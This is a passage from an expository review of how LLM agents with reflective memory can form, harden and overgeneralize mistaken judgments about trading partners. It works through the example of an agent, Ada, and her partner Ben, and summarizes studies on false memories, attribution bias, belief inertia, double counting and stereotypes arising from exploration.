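The puzzle experiments used examples from six types of problem. An agent that was free to keep raw examples eventually sorted them correctly, but its store covered all six types only after 71 steps, or 568 examples. When the researchers made it write lessons from eight new examples at every step, it often merged different types into one lesson. Ada's program could make a similar mistake if it grouped Ben's two missed deliveries with a trade in which another agent took payment and lied about it. All three are broken agreements, but a lesson about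 dishonesty would fit only the last.

Ada's sentence, "Ben is untrustworthy," most closely matches the loss of conditions, because it applies a fact about one shortage to every future trade. In the household environment, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere were worded as if they applied everywhere, and they misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In the science environment, the researchers compared a memory built from the current task alone with one that consolidated all the tasks so far. Over a sequence of 15 tasks, the consolidated memory collected overgeneralized entries about five times as fast, based on a model's labels.

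The third problem appeared when the researchers repeatedly gave the agent puzzles from one family. It kept solving those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Ada's evidence about Ben is just as narrow. Both trades took place during the same shortage, so a conclusion could fit both and still be wrong about how Ben behaves in an ordinary week.

A single bad entry can do noticeable harm. When Zhang and colleagues deleted one entry from a memory used for online shopping, the agent's success rate went up. The entry had encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something.

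### Conclusions from coincidence

In Ada's first two trades, Ben and the shortage always appeared together, so she could not tell from her records which of them predicted a broken agreement. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this kind of coincidence. They gave a small model, Llama-3B, a memory of six film reviews in which every positive review carried the tag "[!]". They then tested it on negative reviews with the tag and positive reviews without it, to see whether it would follow the tag or the text. They also ran the experiment the other way around. In total, they built 40 such memories and tested each with three altered reviews.

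Tran and colleagues use the term false memory for cases in which what a model has picked up from its memory works much worse on a new task than on the remembered ones. They wanted to detect these cases before the model answers, by looking at its hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes the next word. In slightly simplified notation, their measure is

Δ(q′) = average over i of [h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ)]

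Here h is the hidden state, M₋ᵢ is the memory with review i left out, qᵢ is that review, and q′ is the altered review. The result shows how far, and in what direction, the altered review shifts the hidden state compared with a familiar review. A negative review should shift it away from the answer "positive", even if the review carries the tag. If it hardly shifts in that direction, the model is probably relying on the tag.

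The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen false case above a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.92 with the misleading tag present and 0.97 with it removed, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for the best alternatives. These figures measure how well the method detects false memories, not how often such memories form.

Two other results matter more for Ada. When the misleading tag was present, the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.50 at telling false cases from sound ones, which is no better than chance. If that holds for agents like Ada, asking her how sure she is about Ben would not reveal the problem. The second result comes from math word problems, where the model had learned misleading cues, such as associating the word "younger" with addition. The more examples the researchers put into the memory, the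 more often the model followed such a cue when it no longer applied. By analogy, two more broken agreements during the same shortage might make Ada surer about Ben, although they would not help show whether he or the shortage was the cause.

The analogy is limited because the model was small, its memory consisted of examples in the prompt, and it wrote no reflections about them. The study shows that a model can mistake a coincidence for a rule, but not that a reflection step makes this more likely.

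### Do bad events count for more?

None of these mechanisms favors bad conclusions over good ones. If Ben had delivered twice during an unusually good week, Ada might just as easily have stored "Ben is completely reliable." But two things may make negative judgments more likely. One is that bad events could get higher importance scores, as was assumed in the earlier examples.

A case study in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) builds such a bias in deliberately. It uses the Smallville software to simulate a café with two baristas, Dolores and Maeve, and a moody manager, Bernard, who is there to cause friction. The baristas start with the same personality. Maeve has the standard memory, while Dolores has one based on a psychological model called NEVER (Negative Emotional Valence Enhances Recapitulation), which holds that people relive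 bad experiences more strongly. Her retrieval score has a fourth term:

score = recency + relevance + importance + valence

Valence measures how good or bad an event was. The program takes its absolute value, scales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the result by 1.5 if the event was bad. Neutral memories therefore get no bonus, and very bad ones get the largest, which can exceed any of the other three terms.

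The new term could easily change what Ada sees. In the earlier worked example, doubling the weight on recency put Ben's two kept agreements, at 1.75 and 1.46, above the broken one at 1.33. Suppose the broken agreement has a valence strength of 0.8 and the kept ones, being routine, only 0.2. With the new term, the broken agreement scores 2.53 and the kept ones 1.95 and 1.66, so the broken agreement ranks first again.

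Van Duijn and colleagues describe the bias in two ways. In the formula, it acts when the program retrieves a memory, but elsewhere in the chapter it raises the importance score when the program stores one. In a system like Smallville's, where importance scores trigger reflection, only the second version would also make the agent reflect sooner. They write that the bias has measurable effects on behavior, but the chapter, a course exercise, gives no figures. A single run would be weak evidence anyway, since Bernard may treat the two baristas differently.

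It is unclear whether models give negative events more weight than positive ones when nobody designs them to. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) compared GPT-4o's importance ratings for 22 memories with those of 73 people and found that the model's ratings stayed within one standard deviation of the human average, but it did not separate good memories from bad ones. People tend to give negative evidence more weight than positive evidence of equal intensity, according to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), so a model that rates events as people do might share the tendency. Moods also bias memory and judgment in humans and other animals, but *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) found that none of the studies it examined had looked for such effects in language models.

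Even if the ratings were biased, the bias might not carry over into later decisions. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), an evaluator's preference for longer answers passed through memory to later agents, even when consolidation was perfect, but a bias toward authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The experiments did not test a bias toward bad events.

Giving bad events more weight is sometimes right, because they can carry more information. Suppose a reliable partner keeps 95% of its agreements and an unreliable one keeps 60%. A broken agreement is then eight times as likely to come from the unreliable partner (40% against 5%), but a kept one is only about 1.6 times as likely to come from the reliable partner (95% against 60%). Canceling out one broken agreement therefore takes between four and five kept ones. If Ada started with even odds, after two broken agreements and eight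 kept ones she should still lean slightly toward "unreliable", by about 1.6 to 1.

But this calculation assumes that all ten trades happened under the same conditions. If the shortage was so severe that either kind of partner would have failed to deliver, the first two trades are no evidence of which kind Ben is. The eight kept agreements then favor "reliable" by about 40 to 1. With these numbers, forgetting the shortage distorts the conclusion far more than giving bad events any reasonable amount of extra weight.

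### Character or circumstances

The second pressure is the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and underestimate the effect of their situation, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. A related pattern is actor-observer asymmetry. For example, someone who is late blames the traffic, while the person waiting calls them lazy. Ada observes Ben's failures from outside, so a model that had learned this habit from human writing would tend to blame Ben.

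*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models for this asymmetry. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 accounts of failed tasks with deliberately ambiguous causes. Half involved a human user and an agent, and half involved two agents, one planning and one carrying out the plan. Each model judged every account twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Each time, it had to choose between an internal fault, such as a mistake in reasoning, and an external cause, such as vague instructions.

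In the cases with two agents, each model showed the human pattern on 23% to 31% of the accounts, blaming circumstances as the actor and an internal fault as the reviewer. The reverse happened on 3% to 10%. If the models had only been inconsistent, the two figures should have been about equal. In total, the six models blamed an internal fault in 53% to 65% of cases as reviewers but in only 32% to 45% as actors. The accounts had no correct answer, so neither range is wrong in itself, but the difference between them is an error because each model read about the same failure in both roles.

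The results varied more when the other party was human. GPT-5.1 showed the human pattern in only 5% of those cases, compared with 23% when both parties were agents, mostly because it blamed the agent 94% of the time in both roles. Li and colleagues also tested models on failures known to come from missing evidence or faulty reasoning. On financial questions, three models judged the failures from both roles and identified the cause correctly only 43% to 55% of the time.

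These findings partly support the worry about Ada. An "internal fault" in this study is a mistake in one piece of work. Blaming Ben for a missed delivery is a step toward concluding that he is untrustworthy, but the models never had to say what the failing agent was like in general.

Results from other studies are more mixed. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) compared three sizes of Llama model and found that the smaller ones attributed outcomes, especially failures, more to luck or task difficulty, the opposite of the human tendency. The largest leaned more toward internal causes. In *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026), three open models showed biases when explaining social media users' behavior. Giving them the user's goal and the context of the message reduced the bias and improved their classifications. If the same holds for trading partners,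 mentioning the shortage in the prompt when Ada's model reflects could greatly reduce its bias.

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with people. The study paired 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, in a game that 764 people had also played. Each player picks one of nine numbered locations. Higher numbers offer more reward but a greater risk of attack by a predator. The pair is placed halfway between the two choices and shares the result. Each player then divides the credit or blame between the two of them on a scale from 0 to 1.

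On average, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, while the agents claimed only 0.031 more. After an attack, the agents gave less weight than people did to which partner had made the riskier choice. People who gave their partner's interests more weight showed less of the self-serving bias. The agents showed the same link, but it disappeared once Okada and colleagues accounted for the distance between the partners' choices. At least in this one model, how an agent assigned blame did little to predict how far it would accommodate its partner.

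## Why contrary evidence often fails to change the judgment

By the end of the second round, Ada's memory contains the sentence "Ben is untrustworthy". From the third round on, Ben delivers everything he promises, but Ada may keep her judgment for any of three reasons. She may have stopped trading with Ben, so she never learns about the deliveries. She may still trade with him but misread the deliveries, for instance as luck. Or she may read each one correctly but still give the early failures too much weight, because her memory holds them in more than one form. Seeing more of Ben would help if Ada has been avoiding him, but not if she explains away whatever he does.

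### Evidence the agent never collects

By the rule of succession from the previous section, Ada's estimate of Ben's reliability should rise from 0.25 after the two broken agreements to 0.75 after the eight kept ones. But if she stops trading with him after the second round, her estimate stays at 0.25 no matter how reliable he becomes.

Ada's estimate follows correctly from the data she has, and leaving Ben may be sensible. If he delivers with a probability of 0.25, she can expect 0.75 points from delivering to him, so a partner who offers more than that is the better choice for the next trade.

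When an agent stops dealing with partners it distrusts, its mistaken distrust lasts longer than its mistaken trust. Suppose an agent drops any partner who breaks their first two agreements. If its partners each keep 75% of their agreements, one in sixteen will break the first two by chance, and the agent will never find out that it misjudged them. If they keep only 25%, one in sixteen will keep the first two by chance, but the agent will go on trading with them and soon learn that they are unreliable.

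Jerker Denrell, who studies how people and organizations learn, applied this reasoning to human relationships in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). People tend to keep seeing those they like, so a bad first impression reduces the contact that could correct it. This makes bad impressions more stable than good ones. People are more likely to revise a bad impression of each other when they would see each other often anyway. If Ada had to watch Ben's deliveries to everyone else in the market, she could revise her opinion of him without trading with him.

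This bias, known as the hot stove effect, can arise even if Ada only reduces contact. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes a learner who draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more; otherwise, the learner draws one more. The learner then averages all the draws. The expected value of this average should be zero, but it is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up with an average below zero.

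A good start gets diluted and a bad one does not. After an average of +1, ten more draws bring the expected final average down to 1/6. After an average of −1, a single further draw brings it only to −2/3. In general,

expected final average = −σ√k (h − l) e^(−c²k/2σ²) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where k is the number of first draws, σ is the standard deviation, and the learner makes h further draws if the first average is above a cutoff c and l further draws otherwise. The bias disappears when h equals l, and it shrinks as the samples grow.

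Perfect reasoning removes only part of the problem. Denrell shows that the beliefs of Bayesian learners, who take the size of their samples into account, are correct on average. But if they sample more after a good start, most of them still end up too pessimistic (he proves this for normal distributions), and a minority who are too optimistic balance them out. Ada could therefore reason perfectly and still underrate Ben.

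In the repeated game described at the start, by contrast, Ada cannot walk away. She sees Ben's move in every round, even when she defects, so she cannot shield her judgment from contrary evidence by avoiding him. But her defections can change how Ben plays. If he plays tit for tat from the third round, he delivers once and then withholds seven times. Ada's records now show one kept agreement and nine broken ones, and her estimate falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. Every record is accurate, but seven of the nine failures are responses to her own defections.

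*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes the same loop, which it calls "self-reinforcing error", in agents that use software tools. An agent wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always fails, so it never makes the call again and never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. The survey presents this as the main risk of reflective memory but gives no figures on how often it happens.

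Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a wrong starting belief affects an agent's search for evidence. They built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question with a known answer. An agent could search or open documents a total of eight times before it had to answer. In one condition, a user began by suggesting a wrong answer, and in another, the user suggested nothing. The question and documents were the same in both conditions.

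| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) | Drop in how often contrary documents appeared in the results (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The two GPT-5.6 models found far fewer documents that contradicted the suggestion, presumably because they searched for what it had led them to expect. Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found such documents as often as before, but their accuracy still fell, so the harm must have come at a later step. Three other models showed no detectable harm. Language models therefore don't all respond to a wrong hypothesis in the same way, and a result from one model family may not hold for another.

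Xiao and Yu also gave agents a history of ten unsuccessful search steps and compared the results with those from an equally long neutral history. After the unsuccessful steps, most models were less likely to switch to a search strategy that worked. The drop was 63.5 points for Qwen3-Next, between 3.6 and 17.4 points for seven others, and zero for MiniMax M2.5. It made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the failed work as the agent's own or someone else's. If this carries over to judgments of partners, Ada might hold a verdict she inherited from another agent as firmly as one she wrote herself.

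The two experiments show that a sentence in the prompt can keep some current models from finding the evidence against it. The argument about Ada requires this step, but it also requires others. Neither experiment used a reflection. The wrong hypothesis came from a user, whom models may have learned to defer to, and it concerned invented facts, not another agent's conduct.

### Evidence that arrives and changes nothing

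An agent may open a document and still not use it. In another of Xiao and Yu's experiments, the first page of search results always contained one document that supported a wrong answer and one that supported the right answer, and only their order varied. When the misleading document came first, MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 trials in which it had opened the correct document. Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in none of the 58 trials in which it had opened the correct document, but sometimes did so when it had not.

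Reflection can produce the same failure over many attempts. *Honest Lying*, by Dixit, Kamal and Oates, examines old logs of Reflexion, the system that writes a post-mortem after each failed task. GPT-3.5 Turbo had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in a text-based environment, and 50 of the tasks needed at least one reflection. The researchers wanted to know whether the reflections changed as the agent kept failing, so they computed

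repetition rate = near-copies of earlier reflections / all reflections after the first

Dixit and his coauthors call a memory frozen if at least half of its reflections are near-copies, meaning that they score 0.85 or higher against an earlier reflection on a standard measure of text similarity. Of the 50 memories, 16 (32%) were frozen, and none of the 121 reflections in them named the object in the task. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, even though the environment showed it the correct task again at the start of every attempt.

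More specific feedback seems to help. In the household tasks, the agent learned only that it had failed. The same was true in an online shopping environment, where 82% of the memories were frozen. In a set of programming problems, the agent also learned which test its code had failed, and only 17% of the memories were frozen. These tasks differ in many other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. But a broken agreement, like a failure in the household or shopping tasks, doesn't reveal its cause. Ada learns that the goods did not arrive, and unless Ben tells her about the shortage, her model has to supply a reason.

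Repeated notes and repeated failures could go together simply because some tasks are hard. To test this, the researchers reran the 16 frozen tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent completed two of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original runs, so the notes were probably holding it back on those two. It did not complete the other 14 within the ten-attempt limit, so the rerun gives no reason to blame the memory for those failures.

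The record of the original runs is also inconsistent. The paper counts all 16 tasks as unsolved, yet lists how many attempts the agent took to solve each one, from 2 to 14. These numbers add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections, which suggests that the agent stopped reflecting because it had finished the task. If so, agents with a memory completed ten tasks within ten attempts that agents without one could not, and memory helped more often than it hurt. It would also be strange for an agent to succeed when its notes were all about the wrong object. A mismatch between the old logs and the task names could explain both oddities, but the paper mentions no check for one.

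The result may also be specific to an old model. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object, so the model was no longer inventing the task. But the average repetition rate fell only from 0.64 to 0.53, and the model completed two of the 16 tasks.

A study of belief inertia looks at a shorter interval, the moment between an observation and the next action. In the example given by Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an agent sees a knife on a countertop and then reasons that it still needs to find a knife. To track what such an agent takes to be true, they added a yes-or-no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box, and read off the scores that the model gave to the two possible answers:

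belief = [score(yes) − score(no)] with the history − [score(yes) − score(no)] without it

The subtraction removes any tendency to answer yes or no to that question regardless of what has happened.

Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which a trained agent had ignored what it saw. Before the agent acted, its belief about the relevant fact was close to neutral. After acting but before seeing the result, it formed a strong, incorrect belief about what the result would be. The observation then moved the belief slightly in the right direction, but not enough to correct it. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the belief became correct and the agents succeeded more often.

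The incorrect belief was thus an expectation formed just before the evidence arrived. If Ada trades with Ben while the prompt contains "Ben is untrustworthy", she may similarly expect him not to deliver and then give too little weight to the fact that he did. But Wang and colleagues chose their cases because the agents had ignored an observation, so the study shows what happens during such lapses, not how common they are. The beliefs were also about objects, whose state an agent can easily check. Reliability is harder to observe, so an expectation can more easily outweigh the evidence.

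For beliefs about other players, the most relevant measurements come from Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*. In one of their games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent of one of two types, each with its own fixed probabilities of playing A or B. The prompt described both types and listed every past move. From the model's hidden states, the researchers estimated how likely it considered each type, and compared the change after each move with the change that Bayes' rule requires:

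observed change = log(odds of type 1 after the move) − log(odds before it)

required change = log[P(move | type 1) / P(move | type 2)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the model's changes and the required ones. It is 1 if the two are exactly proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

In the repeated games, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor, it fell that far by the third turn. Sobotka and colleagues also measured the size of the changes for Llama 3.1 70B. The changes were about as large as they should have been early in the repeated games, but too small later. The researchers saw a similar decline in other models and games.

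Updates that shrink over time give more weight to whatever happened first. In the earlier example of partners who keep 95% or 60% of their agreements, Ada ended up at about 1.6 to 1 against Ben. Suppose instead that she gives the two failures their full weight but makes only half the required change, in log-odds, after each delivery. The same ten trades then leave her at about 10 to 1 against him. The one-half is an assumption, but any fraction below one would also leave her more suspicious of Ben than full updates would.

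The same study found that the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's hidden states in round 15, and those in the middle were the hardest. In Ada's case, Ben breaks the first agreement and keeps the most recent one, so this pattern does not clearly favor either conclusion about him. The opponents in these games never changed, and there was no reflection step, so the decline occurs without a stored verdict. It is an open question whether a stored verdict would make it worse. The section on cooperation discusses whether models act on such beliefs.

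### Counting the same events twice

An agent that reads every event correctly can still become too confident in a judgment by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose each broken agreement doubles the odds that Ben is untrustworthy. If Ada starts with even odds, his two broken agreements raise them to 4 to 1. Her model then writes "Ben is untrustworthy." If she later treats this sentence as new evidence, worth as much as the two events behind it, the odds rise to 16 to 1. A second reflection on the same events, counted the same way, raises them to 64 to 1, though Ben has still broken only two agreements.

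Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. A piece of evidence should multiply the odds by

P(evidence | Ben is untrustworthy) / P(evidence | Ben is trustworthy)

The error is to count both the events and the model's sentence about them as evidence about Ben. The model wrote the sentence from the records of two broken agreements, and it would have written the same sentence from those records whatever Ben was really like. If Ada already knows about the events, the sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her odds. If she no longer remembers them, the sentence can stand in for them, and a ratio of 4 to 1 is reasonable.

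This error is easy to make in a system like Smallville's. In the worked ranking, Ada's prompt listed the stored judgment and one of the broken agreements it was based on as separate statements.

Suppose now that each kept agreement halves the odds. Ben's eight deliveries then have the following effect:

| What Ada counts | Odds against Ben after round 2 | Odds after eight deliveries | Deliveries needed to reach even odds |
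|---|---|---|---|
| The two events | 4 to 1 | 1 to 64 | 2 |
| The events and one reflection | 16 to 1 | 1 to 16 | 4 |
| The events and two reflections | 64 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 6 |

Ada changes her mind about Ben in every row, so double counting once or twice only delays the correction, but it prevents the correction altogether if it continues. If Ada reflects after every second delivery and the model repeats its old verdict each time, each repetition multiplies the odds by four and cancels the two deliveries before it. The odds then return to the same level after every reflection, however long Ben goes on delivering. Agents do store the same reflection repeatedly, as Julia did in the fishery, although her reflections were favorable. Double counting would similarly protect a good opinion of a partner who had started to cheat.

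It is harder to say whether models treat a reflection as fresh evidence. They can combine evidence correctly when the problem is explicit. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models received the contents of a set of urns, the prior probabilities, a drawn chip and a report, and their answers were correct to within rounding in nine of ten configurations. But Ada's memory contains no probabilities, and nothing in "Ben is untrustworthy" indicates that it repeats the record printed next to it. The finding that agents wrote better lessons when they could not see their earlier ones is compatible with double counting, but other explanations fit it equally well.

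### Hardening by design

Some developers want beliefs to resist change. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIOMIND*, describe a simulation of public debate in which each agent has an opinion b on a policy, from −1 to 1. At every step, the program computes a new opinion:

new b = (1 − ρ)[(1 − λ)b + λS] + ρm

S is the influence of the agent's neighbors, weighted by how much the agent trusts them and how close their opinions are to its own. λ is the agent's susceptibility to that influence. The anchor m is a reference point drawn from the agent's memory, and ρ, between 0.05 and 0.5, is how strongly the anchor holds the opinion in place. The program calculates ρ from a personality profile, giving stronger anchors to agents that are less open to experience or more conscientious.

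After each step, the agent writes a reflection that summarizes the messages it received, how far its opinions moved and how confident it is. The program uses these reflections when it updates the anchor, m. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a closed loop in which accumulated reflection strengthens the anchor. Confidence is 1 minus the total change in the agent's opinions, so an agent whose opinions have not moved gets the highest score. This is close to double counting, since the absence of change is stored as a reason for confidence even if the agent has heard nothing new.

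Applying the rule to Ada shows how strongly ρ affects the result. Suppose her opinion of Ben and her anchor both start at −0.8, λ is 0.2, and the outside influence stays at +0.8. If the anchor never moves and ρ is 0.5, her opinion rises to −0.53 and stays there, even if the favorable influence continues indefinitely. If ρ is 0.05, it rises to +0.47. In one of the system's three settings, the anchor gradually follows the agent's current opinion. Ada would then eventually reach +0.8 even with ρ at 0.5, though more slowly, so an anchor produces a lasting grudge only if it doesn't follow the agent's opinion in this way.

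This is a model of opinions on policy, and its developers chose the rule, so it is not evidence that ordinary reflection steps harden beliefs. Their reason for adding the anchor is more informative, since agents without one gave way too easily. They write that agents in existing simulations tend to converge too quickly on neutral or shared positions on controversial topics and do not sustain disagreements as people do.

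### When models change too easily

Experiments on repeated choice give similar results. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), models and people made 100 choices in each of several tasks. On average, 78% to 91% of the models' choices matched those of a simple player that chooses based on the most recent outcome, a much stronger recency bias than people showed. If Ada behaved this way, she would forgive Ben after his first delivery and condemn him again after his next failure, learning very little about him.

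Models may also change their view when there is no new evidence. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests whether models can track what a user believes over 10 to 50 conversations. In some sessions, the user encounters new evidence and changes their mind. In others, the conversation invites a change but contains no evidence for one. After each session, the model estimates the user's position on several numerical scales, and the researchers compare these estimates with human annotators' ratings.

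One of their scores, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, is the share of sessions with evidence in which the model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. A perfect score is 1. When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.58, GPT-4o 0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B 0.19. All four models' estimates moved more often with evidence than without it, but none of the scores came close to 1. The index alone does not show whether a low score comes from estimates moving too often without evidence or too rarely with it.

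Two further scores should distinguish these errors. Belief Revision Accuracy measures how well the model follows a real change. It is 1 for a perfect update and 0 if the error is as large as the change, as when a model that was right before the change keeps its old belief. The Drift Coherence Score should reward a model for keeping its belief when there is no evidence for changing it. GPT-4o scored 0.83 for revision and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models face a trade-off between stability and adaptability.

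The figures support this only for the strongest models. LLaMA-3 8B scored 0.55 and 0.57, worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both, and across all seven models, those that did better on one score tended to do better on the other. The drift score is also flawed because its formula, as printed, multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the change in the user's true belief. If the true belief does not change during a session, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score, however far its estimate has drifted. The Evidence Sensitivity Index does not have this problem and is the better guide.

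The models in *BeliefShift* date from 2024, and they were following a user's opinions rather than judging a partner's character. The distinction between evidence and pressure still matters for Ada, though. If Ben sends her a friendly message insisting that he has always been reliable, and she replaces her note with "Ben is reliable", she has changed her mind without seeing a delivery.

### What makes an agent stubborn or fickle

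Part of the difference seems to depend on who selects the evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment on the order of search results, putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by between 7.6 and 66 points in the nine models with a clear effect. When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt in full, the order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. The two setups also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a first impression misleads an agent most when it also guides what the agent looks at next. Ada's first impression of Ben can guide what she sees if she chooses her own partners, or if her program searches her memory with a question about Ben's trustworthiness, but not if she automatically receives a full list of his trades.

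The contents of the prompt probably matter too. The agents with frozen memories saw their own past conclusions at every attempt. In the study of repeated choices, models saw mostly outcomes, and the latest outcome had the most influence. Both results would fit a simple account in which models rely on whatever is most prominent in the text, so they keep to a judgment that is written there but change it readily when the text shows a recent event instead. The results on Bayesian coherence complicate this account, because the updates shrank over time even though the prompt contained only a list of moves.

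A single agent could make both errors. While Ada avoids Ben, her verdict stands because nothing challenges it. When he contacts her and asks for another chance, his message is the newest text in the prompt, and she may drop the verdict at once. An experimenter who only sent her such a message would conclude that she holds no grudges, while one who only had Ben deliver without telling her, leaving a record she had to look up, might conclude that she never forgives. A test of whether Ada responds to evidence has to include both deliveries without assurances and assurances without deliveries, and she should change her mind only after the deliveries.

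## From one partner to a stereotype about a group

So far, Ada has judged only Ben. Suppose Ben sells grain, and Ada's next offer comes from Cora, a grain seller she has never met. Ben's record may affect how Ada treats Cora even without a new reflection. If Ada's program searches memory for past dealings with grain sellers, it may retrieve "Ben is untrustworthy" and include that sentence in the prompt for a decision about Cora. A later reflection could then make the generalization explicit by recording "Grain sellers are untrustworthy."

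Ada would be right to learn something about Cora from her experience with Ben. The shortage that stopped his deliveries probably affected other grain sellers too, so "grain sellers may fail to deliver until the shortage ends" would be a better note than any judgment of Ben. But she should not extend a judgment of his character to Cora, because one seller's dishonesty is little evidence about another's.

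A stereotype can also form around a single agent that is no different from the rest. Suppose Ada has four equally careful carriers and happens to give her first fragile load to Dan. The load arrives intact, so she gives him the next one too. After ten such loads, her model might write "Dan is the careful one." Ada has good evidence that Dan is careful but none that the other three are less so, because she never tried them.

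### Why a good start is enough

The avoidance described in the previous section begins with a bad experience, but Dan's reputation grew out of good ones. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued that people can form mistaken impressions of groups just by trying to get the most out of their interactions over time. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2024) extended the argument to stereotypes with more than one dimension, such as "competent but cold".

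Their example is a manager who hires people from four groups for various jobs and learns only how the people she hired performed. If she hires three doctors from one group, the Tufas, and all three do well, the rule of succession gives an estimated success rate of 4/5 for Tufa doctors and 1/2 for doctors from the groups she has not tried. Hiring a fourth Tufa is therefore the safer choice. If members of every group succeed 90% of the time, her estimate for the Tufas will rarely fall below 1/2, so she may never try the others. Doctors from the other groups would have done equally well, so she loses nothing by this and gets no sign that her estimates for them are too low.

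The extra dimensions come from similarities between jobs. A manager who has found that Tufas make good doctors will also try them as veterinarians, since people associate both jobs with skill and kindness. A group that did well in its first cleaning job gets more jobs of that kind. Eventually each group works mostly in one set of similar jobs, and the manager, or anyone watching, may conclude that its members have the traits associated with those jobs.

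Bai and colleagues first showed this in a simulation of 40 hires in which every group had a 90% success rate. The simulated managers used Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible success rate for each group from the manager's current beliefs and picks the group with the highest draw. This gives untried groups an occasional chance, but the managers still spread the groups less evenly over the jobs than managers who chose at random, and their estimates of the groups' traits differed more widely.

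In an online experiment with 1,310 people, some participants made hiring decisions and earned money for successful hires, while others watched a fictional mayor hire at random. The entropy of the choices, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was 0.476 lower among participants who chose for themselves (95% interval 0.437 to 0.514). These participants also rated the groups as 0.343 further apart in trustworthiness and competence (95% interval 0.089 to 0.597), but this effect on beliefs is much less certain than the effect on choices.

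A second experiment, with 807 people, changed how much participants gave up by exploring. They spread their choices more evenly if they earned a bonus for variety, if all groups succeeded less often, or if two of the groups were usually unavailable. Their impressions of the groups also moved closer together, though again less clearly. These results are good evidence that people can form stereotypes because exploring means giving up likely rewards, even without prejudice, overloaded memory or real differences between groups. They don't show how much this contributes to stereotypes outside the laboratory.

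### Identical workers and a boss

Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, looked for the same process among agents working together. The worker agents all ran on the same model with the same prompts and had numbers for names. In each episode, every worker received one random task from a list that included the jobs of data scientist, manager, rehabilitation counselor and janitor. Each task had an 80% chance of success, whichever worker did it. The program announced the results, and the workers then exchanged messages in pairs, in small groups or with everyone.

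In some runs, another agent, the boss, took over after this random phase and assigned tasks based on the full history. The chance of success stayed at 80%. At the end of each phase, the workers assessed one another in writing, and a separate model turned the assessments into lists of the roles that suited each worker.

The agents read a history of results and messages and have no separate reflection step. But a remark such as "person 3 is our best analyst" would enter that history and appear in later prompts, much as a reflection would. The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish the effect of raw events from the effect of written opinions.

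Guo and Xu calculated four indices from the results:

| Index | How they calculate it | Average over all runs | Random assignment | Boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role Stereotyping Index | (highest category score / total of all scores) × ln(number of categories) | 0.79 | about 0.7 | about 0.9 |
| Group Bias Coefficient | share of evaluations that agree × (1 − normalized entropy of the ratings) | 0.55 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.6–0.8 |
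| Competence Attribution Index | difference between average ratings for high- and low-competence jobs / largest possible difference | 0.22 | 0.16–0.22 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Stereotype Intensity Index | √(warmth² + competence²) / 2√2, using normalized scores | 0.41 | lower | generally higher, with large swings |

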